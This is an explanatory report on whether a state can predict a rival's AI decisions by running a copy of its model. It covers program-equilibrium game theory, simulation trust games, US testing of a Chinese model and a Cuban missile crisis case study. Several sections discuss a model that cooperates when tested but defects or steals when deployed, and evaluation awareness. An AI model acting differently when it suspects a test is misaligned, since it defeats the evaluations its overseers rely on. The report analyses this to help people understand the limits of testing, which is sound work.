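# Can a simulated decision predict what a rival's AI will really do?

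## What running a rival's model shows

A large language model is a program that takes in text and responds with text or by acting through other software. Its behavior depends on that text and on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run a copy. A government that obtains its rival's model can present it with an invented crisis, see what it decides, and repeat this a thousand times in an afternoon. Game theorists call this simulating the other player. Some hope it will help parties who distrust each other cooperate, since one side could check beforehand what the other side's AI will do.

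A state can study a rival's president for decades and still have to guess what the president will do. People have no source code, so nobody can really "run" them, as the game theorist Caspar Oesterheld remarked to Filan in the podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. A state with a copy of a rival's AI model can run it, but the copy responds to a crisis that the tester wrote, which may differ from the one the rival's own model eventually faces.

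Governments already run rivals' models. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud hardware it had set up itself. DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so CAISI did not need to steal them. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings, including its system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of what a model reads), and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own benchmark scores to rule out a configuration error. It has since made a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3. These tests measured ability, such as whether the model can solve a maths problem or exploit a software flaw. Testing whether a model would back down in a standoff is different because there is no correct answer to score against, but it can be done with the same equipment.

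Militaries want these models for their own use. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a US congressional report that includes Chinese military procurement records. According to those records, China's military sought servers in January 2026 for an "intelligent command information system" that would support development work with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request in May named four families of Chinese models and required them to work on an internal military network with no internet access. These records show what the military wanted to buy, but the congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which it had used DeepSeek.

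### Two states and a payoff table

Two hypothetical states, A and B, face each other with missile forces. Each must either pull its missiles back or hold them where they are, without first seeing the other's move. A has a copy of the model that B relies on. The table shows how good each outcome is for each state, with A's number first.

| | B pulls back | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| **A pulls back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
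| **A holds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a matrix game, meaning that a table of players, actions and payoffs describes it completely. If B pulls back, A gets 3 by pulling back too and 4 by holding. If B holds, A gets 0 by pulling back and 1 by holding. Holding gives A one more point whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both hold and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both pulled back. Both holding is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual withdrawal is not an equilibrium, because either state could get 4 instead of 3 by holding.

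This game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Oesterheld's description of it to Filan gives the same numbers. Each player either takes 1 for itself or gives 3 to the other, and cares only about its own total.

Real missile decisions are messier, and people are supposed to make them. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human, not an AI, must control the decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) starts from that agreement. So "relies on" may mean only that B's model assesses the crisis and recommends a move, and that B's president usually takes the advice. In that case, the president is another thing A has no copy of. For simplicity, this example assumes that B does whatever its model picks.

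Knowing B's choice in advance doesn't help A choose its own move in this table, because A's best reply is to hold, whatever B does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) assumes that the simulator always plays the best reply to what the simulation reveals. That works in the paper's main example, where Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her $100,000 in savings. Her best reply to an honest AI is to trust it, so simulating the AI is all she needs to do. Even if the simulation costs her $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which she and the company both come out ahead. But A's best reply to a B that pulls back is to take advantage of it. B can anticipate this, so A leaves its copy of B's model unused.

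The copy becomes useful once A can tie its own hands. Suppose A commits itself, in a way that B believes, to pull back if the copy of B's model pulls back and to hold if the copy holds. Two of the four cells drop out of the table, provided that the copy and the original choose alike. A B whose model pulls back now gets 3, and a B whose model holds gets 1, so pulling back pays. Oesterheld makes the same point in the interview with Filan about a player who moves first with a program that runs the opponent's program and copies its choice. (There are also programs that cooperate by running each other, which is harder to arrange.)

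That proviso is crucial because if the copy pulls back and the real B holds, A gets 0 and B gets 4, the worst outcome in the table for A and the best for B. B therefore has an incentive to field a model that pulls back when A tests it but holds when deployed. Even if B isn't trying to deceive A, the model may choose differently in the two settings because it receives different inputs.

### What a run is a sample of

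A model's context is everything it receives before it acts: instructions, documents, messages, memory and the outputs of its tools. Training fixes how the model turns each context into probabilities for possible actions, and the software that runs the model then samples an action from them. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) similarly suggests treating a language model as a program whose output depends on its architecture, its weights, the initial prompt and sampling settings such as the "temperature", which controls how random the output is.

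A builds one context and feeds it to the copy. Call this simulated context S. B's deployed model will have another in front of it when the actual decision comes, the real context R. There are then two quantities to keep apart:

P(pull back | S)  and  P(pull back | R)

Each time A runs its rival B's model, it samples whether the model pulls back when given text that A wrote. To predict what the model will do in a real crisis, A needs the probability that it pulls back when given the inputs from that crisis.

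More runs improve only A's estimate of P(pull back | S), the chance that the model pulls back in the simulation. If A runs the copy 1,000 times and it pulls back 980 times, A can put that chance at 98 per cent, give or take about one point. Repeated runs are also good at catching occasional bad behaviour. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) analyses a tester who deploys an agent only if it behaves in every trial, and finds that if the agent has a fixed chance of misbehaving, its chance of passing falls exponentially with the number of trials. A model that holds its missiles in 5 per cent of runs has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing 100 runs. But that 5 per cent is the rate in S. A model that never holds in S but usually holds in R will pass however many times A runs it.

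Even if S and R are identical, A learns only the probability of each move B might make. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a simulator who learns the other player's probabilities from one who learns the exact move. In its example, a robot plays rock-paper-scissors and picks each option a third of the time. Knowing those probabilities doesn't help an opponent, but knowing the exact move wins every round. To learn the exact move, A would have to predict B's random draws as well as copy its model.

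That can undermine cooperation. In their version of the trust game, Alice gains 20 if Bob's robot is honest and loses 100 if it steals. Once she has paid to see the probabilities, a robot that is honest only about 83 per cent of the time is still just worth trusting, so Bob has no reason to send a better one. Alice then earns too little to cover the cost of looking, and cooperation breaks down. A has a similar problem. It must decide what rate of pulling back to accept from the copy, and B has every reason to pull back only slightly more often than that.

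In practice S and R are never identical, and they don't need to be. Fidelity is how closely the simulated context matches the real one in the respects that affect the model's choice. If date formats don't affect that choice, A could get them wrong on every cable in the file and its prediction would be no worse. But A could also reproduce forty pages of briefing word for word, omit one sentence in which B's president forbids being the first to withdraw, and get the wrong answer every time.

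The copy helps A find out which details change the model's choice, since A can run it repeatedly with and without the president's sentence. But the runs cannot show whether the president will write that sentence, because that depends on B's government in a crisis that has not happened yet, and the model's weights do not contain that information.

### Three conditions for transfer

Transfer is the carrying over of behaviour seen in simulation to the real decision. For A to rely on it, three things have to be true:

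1. The model and the scaffold that A tests are the ones that B deploys. (The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.)
2. The simulated context agrees with the real one wherever the model's choice depends on it.
3. The model does not act differently because it takes the run for a test.

In their 2023 game theory paper, Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The other party might hand over fake source code or change the code after sharing it, and the approach depends on simulated agents being unable to tell simulation from reality. The researchers expect this last requirement to become harder to meet as situations grow more complicated and AI agents more capable.

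Even getting the right model is difficult. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in its joint report with the House's select committee on China, points out that a user can download, adapt and rename a model, and that the result keeps the original's training with no disclosure of its origin. One of the Chinese procurement notices that IANS describes, from October 2024, asked for models that the military could adapt for local use on its own network. A rival that downloaded the public version of such a model would be testing a related model rather than the one in service. The scaffold matters too. CAISI reports that its scores on one software engineering benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same models, and attributes this to likely differences in system prompts, scaffolding and the amount of text that each evaluator allows a model to use. Such differences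 could presumably also change a model's decision about missiles.

From here on, this report assumes that A has the same weights and scaffold that B uses, whether A stole them, got them under a treaty, or B shared them in order to be believed. It is still uncertain whether A can give the copy the right context, and whether the copy will treat that context as real.

There is a decent argument that A can reproduce the context. A model receives information about the world only as a stream of bits, so nothing in principle prevents a tester from supplying the same bits, as Kovarik and colleagues argue in their paper on joint simulation. In their clearest example, Alice and Bob each submit a program to a trusted third party, Cecile. The programs read a list of numbers and return a sum between 0 and 100,000 dollars, and Cecile donates to charity accordingly. No program could distinguish a rehearsal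 from the real thing, because nothing from outside reaches it. But if the programs send the money from their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile has to build replicas of the banks' systems, including everything a program could look up there. Kovarik and colleagues think it plausible that the difficulty rises sharply with the amount of contact between the agent and the world. A model that advises a government in a missile crisis, with access to its cables and radar reports, is much closer to the bank-account case.

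The worry about tests concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it may be in a test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations stay informative about deployment only if they allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically.

Strictly speaking, this worry is part of the one about context. If the model behaves differently because something in the file suggests a test, then S and R differ in a way that affects the choice, and fidelity has failed. I treat it separately because A could get every missile count and treaty clause right and still reveal the simulation by making the briefing too neat. A model that has been through many invented crises may well suspect that the real one is invented too. If it is equally suspicious in both cases,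 the suspicion need not make its two choices differ.

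## Simulation when the game is fully written down

In some games the simulated context and the real one are identical by construction, so a player who runs the other side's program can rely on the result. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1980s. Many of the formal results about cooperation between AI systems that can inspect each other concern these games.

### Programs that read each other

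Suppose A and B each submit a computer program that chooses a move for them. Each program reads the text of the other and returns either "pull back" or "hold", and the payoffs are the ones in the table above. Neither state can change its program after submitting it, so submitting one gives A the commitment it needed earlier. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game, in which the players choose programs.

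The term "program equilibrium" dates from 2004, although others had described the setting before. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* builds on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. His program for the Prisoner's Dilemma compares the two players' program files and cooperates if they are identical, but defects otherwise.

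If A and B both submit this program, the files match, so both pull back and each gets 3. If B submits anything else, the files differ and A's program holds. B can then get at most 1, so B loses at least 2 points by switching.

The same trick can also support much less attractive bargains. Tennenholtz proves that programs like this can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, including at random, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. For A and B that minimum is 1. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of one player who always cooperates while the other cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. With the payoffs used here, the first player would average 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player accepts this because any other program would get it at most 1.

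File comparison is also brittle. Both programs will hold if B's file contains one extra space, as Oesterheld pointed out in the same interview, or if it states the same rule in the opposite order ("if the files differ, hold; otherwise pull back"). Two rival states that each train their own model will never submit identical files, so if they used this program, both would always hold.

### Ending the loop

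The obvious repair is to respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. A's program could run B's program and copy its move. But B's program may well do the same. Then A's program runs B's, which runs A's, and so on forever, so neither program ever returns a move.

One way out is to replace running with reasoning, as Barasz et al. (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, do with programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will. A simpler way is a program that Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, introduced, known as the ε-grounded Fair Bot. It needs only two instructions:

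1. With probability ε, pull back without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with this program as its input, and make the same move.

Here ε (epsilon) is a fixed number between 0 and 1, usually small. Suppose ε = 0.1 and both states submit this program. A's program pulls back immediately one time in ten, and otherwise runs a copy of B's. That copy makes its own random draw and, nine times out of ten, runs a copy of A's. Eventually some copy gets the one-in-ten draw and pulls back. The copy that ran it then pulls back too, and so on up the chain to the real program, so both states always pull back. The chain contains (1−ε)/ε simulations on average, which is nine here, and has only about a half per cent chance of reaching 50.

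Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded program to tit for tat, a well-known strategy for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma many times against the same opponent. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the opponent's last move. The ε-grounded program does much the same in a one-round game, using simulated moves as the earlier rounds.

Could B do better by cheating? Suppose B hands in a program that always holds. With probability ε, A's program pulls back blindly and B gets 4. Otherwise A's program runs B's, sees it hold, and holds as well, so B gets 1. B's average is

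4ε + 1(1−ε) = 1 + 3ε

B would have received 3 by pulling back. Cheating averages 1 + 3ε, so B gains nothing by it as long as ε is at most 2/3. At ε = 0.1, cheating averages only 1.3. Holding only some of the time doesn't help B either. For each percentage point by which B holds more often, it gains 0.01 directly but loses 0.03(1−ε) because A's program also holds more often.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives the same limit for the same payoffs. Cooperation is still an equilibrium if the two states choose different values of ε, as long as both values are from 0 to 2/3 and at least one is above 0. The note also proves that the program cooperates with the proof-based ones. Extra spaces no longer matter, since the program responds only to moves.

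The program pulls back even against a program that would pull back regardless, so A misses the chance to hold and take 4. Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad this is, because a program that looks easy to exploit may come from someone who knows this literature and has submitted it alongside others that check how you treat such programs.

The problem is more serious with three states, because A's program has to run two others, each of those runs two more, and the simulations multiply faster than the ε rule ends them. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that for small ε the chance of such a tree of simulations ever finishing is at most ε/(1−ε), or about 11 per cent at ε = 0.1. The paper's solution gives each program a long list of random numbers. The program finds the first number below ε, and that number's position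 determines which round of an imaginary repeated game the program is in. In round one it moves at once. In a later round it runs all the programs, including itself, on shortened copies of the list, which puts them in earlier rounds, and then responds to the whole history of moves. The simulations all stop together because they use the same list. If the players share one public list, the programs can sustain any outcome that gives every player more than the others could hold it down to. The method also suits large neural networks, which are hard to prove anything about.

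### Why these simulations are exact

B's real move is prog_B(prog_A), the result of running B's program with A's program as its input. When A's program simulates B, it also computes prog_B(prog_A). The real and simulated decisions agree because they are the same calculation, done twice. If B's program makes random draws, the probability of each move is the same both times, though the move itself may differ. In the terms used earlier, S and R are the same context. A can easily reproduce this context because it consists entirely of a file that A wrote.

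B also can't submit a program that pulls back only when A simulates it, because nothing in the program's input distinguishes a simulation from actual play. Cooper and colleagues likewise note that in their own scheme, a simulated program can't determine how many rounds come after its own, so it can't determine whether it is being simulated.

Even when the players, actions and payoffs are all in the table, a simulation can use different random numbers from the real program. If the players have no public list of random numbers, A has to run B's program on A's own private list, while the real B uses another. A's prediction can then be quite different from what B does, as Oesterheld explained to Filan. In a game with three players, one of them can exploit this by cheating at random moments. The other two catch the cheat in different simulations, or only one of them does, so they fail to punish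 it together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that work purely by simulation cannot sustain some of the cooperative outcomes that Tennenholtz's file comparison can.

Some real decisions come close to this ideal. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to decide where its money goes. Cooper and colleagues mention smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. They also suggest treating language models this way, with the prompts as the programs. B would then have to hand over its model and the complete prompt, and guarantee that nothing else would reach the model before it chose. A government could do that for a narrow decision prepared in advance. A government in a missile crisis seems much less likely to forbid its staff to send the model new information. Oesterheld expects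 that in practice players usually won't see each other's full source code.

### Paying for a look

In program games, both sides can inspect each other's programs for free. The trust game of Kovařík and colleagues is closer to A's position because only one side can simulate the other, and each run costs money. In this game, Alice considers letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000. If the AI is honest, it makes a profit of $50,000, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If Bobble has told it to steal, it takes all $150,000. Alice therefore gains $25,000 or loses $100,000, and if she walks away, both sides get nothing. Without simulation, Bobble cheats with high probability and Alice walks away in every equilibrium.

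Now Alice can pay 7 to have a programmer run the AI in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. If she always did so, Bobble would always be honest. But then she would be wasting 7 every time, so she would be tempted to skip the check, and Bobble would be tempted to cheat again. The equilibrium in which they do business is a balance between these temptations:

- Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. A run costs Alice 7 and saves her 100 whenever the AI would have stolen, so at this rate of cheating it is worth exactly what she pays.
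- Alice runs the AI five times out of six and trusts it blindly the sixth time. A thieving AI gets 150 only when she hasn't checked, which averages 25, the same as an honest one earns.

On average Alice gains 16.25 and Bobble gains 25. Alice still gets robbed about 1.2 per cent of the time, when Bobble cheats and she has not run the simulation. The equilibrium in which she expects cheating and walks away without simulating also still exists.

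Lowering the price of a simulation run makes Bobble cheat less often but doesn't change how often Alice checks. At a price of 3.5, Bobble would cheat only 3.5 per cent of the time, while Alice would still check five times out of six because that rate removes Bobble's temptation to cheat. A state with its own copy of a rival's model pays almost nothing for each run, so if A were in Alice's position, B would almost always be honest.

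All of this depends on the AI not learning of the simulation or not being able to react to it, which Kovařík and colleagues explicitly assume. They also assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and captures every part of the other agent, and they say later work will have to drop both assumptions. The closest existing theory they cite is Halpern and Pass's work on "translucent" players, who each get a free but unreliable glimpse of what the other intends to do. If Bobble's AI could be honest in the sandbox and steal outside it, Alice would pay 7 for each check and get no protection.

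### When the copy is sometimes wrong

Let the match rate, f, be the probability that the simulated choice is the same as the real one. In the games above, f is 1. If the two choices were independent and each went either way half the time, f would be 0.5. The thresholds below are derived in this report from the two games and do not appear in the papers.

Begin with A and B, and let A use the ε-grounded program with a copy of B's model that matches the real one with probability f. If B really pulls back, A does so with probability ε + (1−ε)f. If B really holds, A still pulls back with probability ε + (1−ε)(1−f). In this payoff table, A pulling back is worth 3 points to B whatever B does, and holding is worth 1 more point to B whatever A does. Pulling back therefore pays B when

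3(1−ε)(2f−1) ≥ 1, or f ≥ 1/2 + 1/(6(1−ε))

At ε = 0.1, this is about 0.685. Setting f = 1 gives the earlier limit of 2/3 on ε. A copy that is wrong 30% of the time would still be just accurate enough, because at f = 0.7 B averages 2.19 by pulling back and 2.11 by holding.

That threshold is surprisingly low, but it assumes that the copy errs equally often in both directions. B's incentive depends on how much more often the copy pulls back when the real B is going to pull back than when it is going to hold. At ε = 0.1, this gap has to be at least 0.37. A model that pulls back in every simulation and in 90 per cent of real decisions has a match rate of 0.9, well above the threshold, but a gap of zero. A would pull back whatever B really did, so B would lose nothing by holding every time.

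Errors also build up when both states use the program, because each simulation contains another. Suppose every simulated move has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. At ε = 0.1, chains average nine simulations, and each state pulls back only about 68 per cent of the time. Raising ε to 0.5 shortens the average chain to one simulation and raises the figure to 92 per cent. But A then pulls back without simulating B half the time, and the match rate needed to make pulling back worthwhile for B rises to 0.83.

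Alice, by contrast, has just watched the AI behave honestly in the sandbox and has to decide whether to trust it with her savings. Let f now be the match rate among runs that come out honest. Trusting the AI brings her 25f − 100(1−f) on average, which is positive only if f is above 0.8. If she also wants to recover the 7 she paid, and every run comes out honest, f has to be at least 0.856. (If she knew in advance that every run would come out honest, she could save the 7.) If only half the runs come out honest, her gains from those runs must also cover the cost of the others, so f has to be at least 0.912.

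An overall match rate can badly mislead her. Suppose 20 of 100 AIs would really be honest, and a simulation is right 90 per cent of the time for both honest and dishonest AIs. It shows 18 of the 20 honest AIs as honest, but also 8 of the 80 dishonest ones. Of the 26 that pass, 69 per cent are honest, which is below the 80 per cent she needs.

Alice's first calculation works for any decision of this kind. If trusting a rival that keeps its side brings a gain of G, and trusting one that doesn't brings a loss of L, both compared with not trusting it, then trust pays when

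f ≥ L/(L+G)

| Decision | Gain | Loss | Match rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pulls back, compared with both holding | 2 | 1 | 33.3% |
| Alice trusts the AI with her savings | 25 | 100 | 80% |
| Loss is 10 times the gain | 1 | 10 | 90.9% |
| Loss is 100 times the gain | 1 | 100 | 99.0% |
| Loss is 1,000 times the gain | 1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The first row appears to allow so many mismatches because, in the payoff table, a state that pulls back while its rival holds ends up just one point worse off than if both had held. A real government might fear a war or the loss of its missile force. If it thinks the possible loss is a thousand times the gain, it can tolerate about one mismatch in a thousand.

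To be 95 per cent confident that simulated choices match real ones at least 99.9 per cent of the time, A would need to compare roughly 3,000 pairs and find no mismatches. No state has made 3,000 decisions in missile crises, so A would have to argue for the figure indirectly, from how completely it had reproduced the situation that B's model will face.

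## What a crisis between states leaves unspecified

To reproduce the situation B's model will face, A first has to know what it consists of. The missile game has two players with two moves each, and eight payoffs. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) breaks games down into players, actions, payoffs and information, and the order and timing of moves matter too. A crisis between states has all these parts, but nobody writes them down beforehand, and some change as it unfolds.

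The Cuban missile crisis is a well-documented example. In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade to keep further weapons out, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

### From a payoff table to a real crisis

The missile game has two players, but the 1962 crisis had at least three, because Cuba had aims of its own. The Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan spent much of November in Havana, trying to get Fidel Castro to accept the Soviet withdrawal. Meanwhile, Castro ordered his gunners to fire on low-flying American planes. Mikoyan came to realize that Moscow couldn't really control its ally, according to the National Security Archive (2013), a research institute that has published many of the Soviet documents. Governments also have factions. Kennedy's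 generals wanted an invasion while he sought a settlement.

Nobody had a list of the possible moves either. Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, thought that even Kennedy's choice to call his blockade a "quarantine" mattered. In a 1987 essay that Conversable Economist (2020) quotes, he treats the blockade mainly as a message to Khrushchev about US intentions. On the Soviet side, when Mikoyan had to explain to Castro why Moscow was removing nuclear weapons it had promised to leave, he proposed citing an "unpublished law" against giving such weapons to other countries, a move few analysts in Washington would have thought of.

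A payoff table holds each side's preferences fixed, but in a crisis they can change. The Soviet leadership changed its mind about the smaller nuclear weapons in Cuba twice in less than four weeks, so a prediction based on what it wanted in October would have been wrong by the end of November. On 28 October it meant to keep them there under Soviet control. On 8 November Mikoyan suggested gradually handing the remaining weapons over to the Cuban army, and Moscow approved. By 22 November both he and Moscow had decided to bring the warheads home because Cuba now seemed too unpredictable to be trusted with them.

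Each player in the missile game also knows everything in the table. In a crisis, both sides have secrets and often good reasons to mislead each other. Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba for 59 days without US intelligence detecting any of them.

Finally, A and B each move once, at the same time. In 1962 nobody knew how many moves there would be or how long they had to make them. On 25 October officials in Washington worried that the blockade was becoming "static" while work on the missile sites continued. Two officers assigned to find ways to escalate the blockade returned with a plan after three hours, as the National Security Archive's *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis* recounts. Khrushchev's announcement on 28 October didn't end the crisis. Coleman (2007) notes in *The Missiles of November, December, January, February* that American readiness to invade peaked on 15 November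 and that the blockade lasted until the 20th.

### What would reach the model

Suppose that B's model advises its president through a crisis like this one. When it recommends a move, its context might include:

- **Private instructions**, such as what B will never concede and when the model may recommend force.
- **Live reports** from radar, spies and embassies, some of them wrong and some contradicting each other.
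- **Tool outputs**, meaning whatever came back when the model searched a database or ran a planning program.
- **Memory** of the previous days, including its own earlier advice and what came of it.
- **Messages from officials**, who ask questions, object, and let slip what the president would like to hear.

A at least knows what it has done itself, which belongs in this file, but it may not know whether its own messages arrived. In October 1962 the United States publicly announced the signals its navy would use to order submarines to the surface. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Heitchue, 2022) reviews the evidence on whether the Soviet captains ever heard about them. One historian writes that Moscow never passed the message on, while another writes that a Soviet admiral sent it against his commander-in-chief's wishes. The captains later denied receiving it, but they had orders to keep their voyage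 secret and might have denied it anyway. Historians with access to both sides' records still disagree about whether the message reached the captains, and A would have to guess within days.

The file also depends on what the model does. Its searches determine which tool outputs the file contains. Its advice on Monday affects what B does on Tuesday, how A responds, and so what Wednesday's reports contain. To simulate a week, A has to simulate its own government as well as B's, and a small early mistake can lead to a quite different file by the end.

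### Theories of incomplete descriptions

Decision theorists have long worried about choices whose description leaves things out. Leonard Savage founded modern Bayesian decision theory, in which a person gives each possible state of the world a probability and picks the action with the best average result. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it "preposterous" to use his theory outside what he called a small world. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the idea with two proverbs that Savage used. You can always look before you leap in a small world, because you can work out in advance what you would make of any news that might arrive, but in a large world you have to cross some bridges when you come to them. Binmore adds that a game is a small world "almost by definition".

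Savage's approach is still useful to A. If A doesn't know what B's president will tell the model, it can write several versions of the briefing, S₁, S₂ and so on, give each a probability p, and average the results:

P(pull back) = p₁ × P(pull back | S₁) + p₂ × P(pull back | S₂) + …

Suppose A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the president forbids being the first to withdraw. The copy pulls back in 5 per cent of runs with that order and in 95 per cent without it. A's forecast is then 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.7 × 0.95, or 68 per cent. This is a sensible way to handle any uncertainty that A can name, but if the real briefing resembles none of the versions, the forecast omits it. A can set aside some probability for "something else", but it has no text to give the copy for that case. Savage's axioms require only that A's probabilities be consistent and, as Binmore stresses, do not address whether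 they are accurate.

Savage's theory is about a single decision-maker, whereas hypergames, which Bennett introduced in the 1970s, deal with several players who each see a different game. Each player has its own idea of who is playing, what they can do and which outcomes they prefer. Trencsenyi and colleagues give the example of rock-paper-scissors where one player doesn't know that scissors is allowed. They compare it to a well-known hypergame analysis of the fall of France in 1940, in which the defenders had not anticipated the route the Germans took. In the simplest hypergames no player suspects that the others see things differently, but in more elaborate ones players have beliefs about each other's games, and beliefs about those beliefs.

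Here is how that could spoil A's simulation. Suppose A has promised to copy whatever B's model does. If B trusts the promise, pulling back is worth 3 to B and holding is worth 1. But B's generals see a third move for A. Missiles on the road are easy targets, and A might strike them, which would leave B with −10. If the generals put the chance of this at q, pulling back is worth

3(1 − q) − 10q = 3 − 13q

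and B does better to hold once q is above 2/13, or about 15 per cent. A has never considered such a strike, so its simulated briefing doesn't mention one, and the copy pulls back in every run. The real model reads the generals' memo and holds.

Something similar happened in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American officials saw the missiles mainly as a threat to the United States. The National Security Archive later obtained files on Operation Mongoose, the secret American campaign against Castro. The files supported what the Soviets and Cubans had always maintained, that fear of an American invasion was a leading reason for sending the missiles. In a long study after the crisis, the CIA (1964) tried to work out why Khrushchev had believed his conduct was rational. Analysts can use a hypergame to write down such a difference between two sides' views once they have noticed it, but it doesn't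 help them notice it. Trencsenyi and colleagues observe that the method began as a tool for studying past conflicts.

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) deals with moves that a player doesn't know about. In its example, the first player can stop and take 1, or continue and let the second player choose between two moves. One of those moves would give the first player 0, and the other would give her more than 1. If she doesn't know that the better move exists, she stops. The usual methods for games with hidden information don't cover this case, because they assume that every player is aware of all the possible moves.

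Halpern and Rêgo write out one game for every view of the situation that some player might hold, plus one for the modeler, who knows all the moves. They prove that an equilibrium always exists. If a player suspects that the other side has a move she doesn't know about, her version of the game includes a "virtual" move in its place. She then roughly estimates the value of what might follow, as a chess program evaluates a position when it can't search any further. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that a country that suspects its enemy of having an unknown weapon might be more willing to make peace.

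That seems right, but it is guidance for A on how to be cautious, not a prediction of what B will do. A can't put a virtual move in B's briefing, because B knows what its own weapon is. Nobody in a real crisis has the game as the modeler specifies it.

Schelling described the difficulty in the same 1987 essay when he wrote that a person, however rigorous or imaginative, cannot "draw up a list of the things that would never occur to him". He meant this as an argument for war games, since another player may do something you hadn't thought of. A copy of B's model could be useful for the same reason. If A prompts it for possible moves instead of giving it two to choose from, it may produce one that A's analysts had missed. But it can't produce one that uses a secret weapon described only in B's files.

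### Washington's briefing on 27 October 1962

Imagine that Khrushchev had relied on an AI adviser and that Washington had an exact copy. On 27 October, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American officials try to write the same briefing that the real adviser is reading in Moscow.

They would have got some important things right. According to a report released by the National Security Archive (2022), American analysts judged from photographs taken that day that all 24 medium-range missile launchers were operational. The Soviet commander reported the same. Five weeks earlier they would have done much worse. Smith recalls in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that an official estimate of 19 September concluded that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles in Cuba. Sherman Kent, who was in charge of these estimates, later admitted in an article published by the CIA that they had come down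 "on the wrong side".

The table compares the rest of the briefing with what historians now know. The American troop count comes from the U.S. State Department's 1963 *Report prepared for the Executive Committee, February 5*. The information on the submarine B-59 comes from Burr and Blanton's *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2002) and a later collection from the National Security Archive (2022).

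| | What Washington could have written | What was true | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet troops in Cuba | At most about 23,000, judging by its later count | Almost 43,000 | U.S. State Department; National Security Archive |
| Luna short-range rockets | Launchers present, nuclear warheads possible | 12 nuclear warheads | Coleman; National Security Archive |
| FKR cruise missiles | Coastal defence missiles with ordinary explosives | 80 nuclear warheads | Coleman; National Security Archive |
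| Il-28 bombers | Bombers present, no nuclear bombs detected | 6 nuclear bombs | National Security Archive |
| Who could fire the smaller nuclear weapons | Not known | Moscow banned their use without its order on 27 October; earlier permission is disputed | National Security Archive; Coleman |
| Submarine B-59 | A submarine to be forced to the surface | It carried a nuclear torpedo | Burr and Blanton; National Security Archive |

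The troop figure gives Washington too much credit. In February 1963 officials believed that 17,000 Soviet personnel remained and that 5,000 to 6,000 had left, which implies a peak of 22,000 to 23,000, little more than half the true number. They probably did not have a better count the previous October. A document from the National Security Archive shows that in August the president's intelligence summary had reported that the new arrivals probably included no combat troops.

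Historians disagree about whether American officials thought the Luna rockets in Cuba might have nuclear warheads. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said decades later that nobody had believed there were tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, meaning short-range ones for use on a battlefield. According to the National Security Archive's 2013 account, American planners discounted the possibility. Coleman shows that this goes too far. Kennedy and his advisers were briefed on the launchers in a White House recording from 26 October, and officials came to assume that the warheads were there too. Much of the discussion Coleman cites took place in the following weeks and months, so it is harder to say how seriously they took the danger on the 27th. Still, Savage's method handles this sort of uncertainty well, because Washington could have run its copy with and without nuclear warheads on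 the Lunas and compared the results.

The FKR missiles are a much worse problem. American analysts counted about 150 cruise missiles in Cuba, which was fairly accurate, but they took them all for coastal defence missiles. Some were nuclear FKRs, and one of their tasks was to destroy the American naval base at Guantánamo Bay. No one in Washington had a reason to doubt the briefing, so no one would have thought to write a second version with 80 more nuclear warheads in it. Yet Khrushchev's adviser would have known about the warheads, and they surely mattered to any advice about how to respond to an invasion.

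It is still not clear who could have fired these weapons. A Soviet general said in 1992 that commanders in Cuba had advance permission to use them against an American landing, but the written order giving that permission was never signed. Coleman sides with the historians who conclude that the commanders had no such authority, while the National Security Archive thinks they had probably been told orally that they did. Either way, Moscow's cable forbidding them to act alone went out on the same day that Washington was writing our imaginary briefing.

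### Advice and conduct

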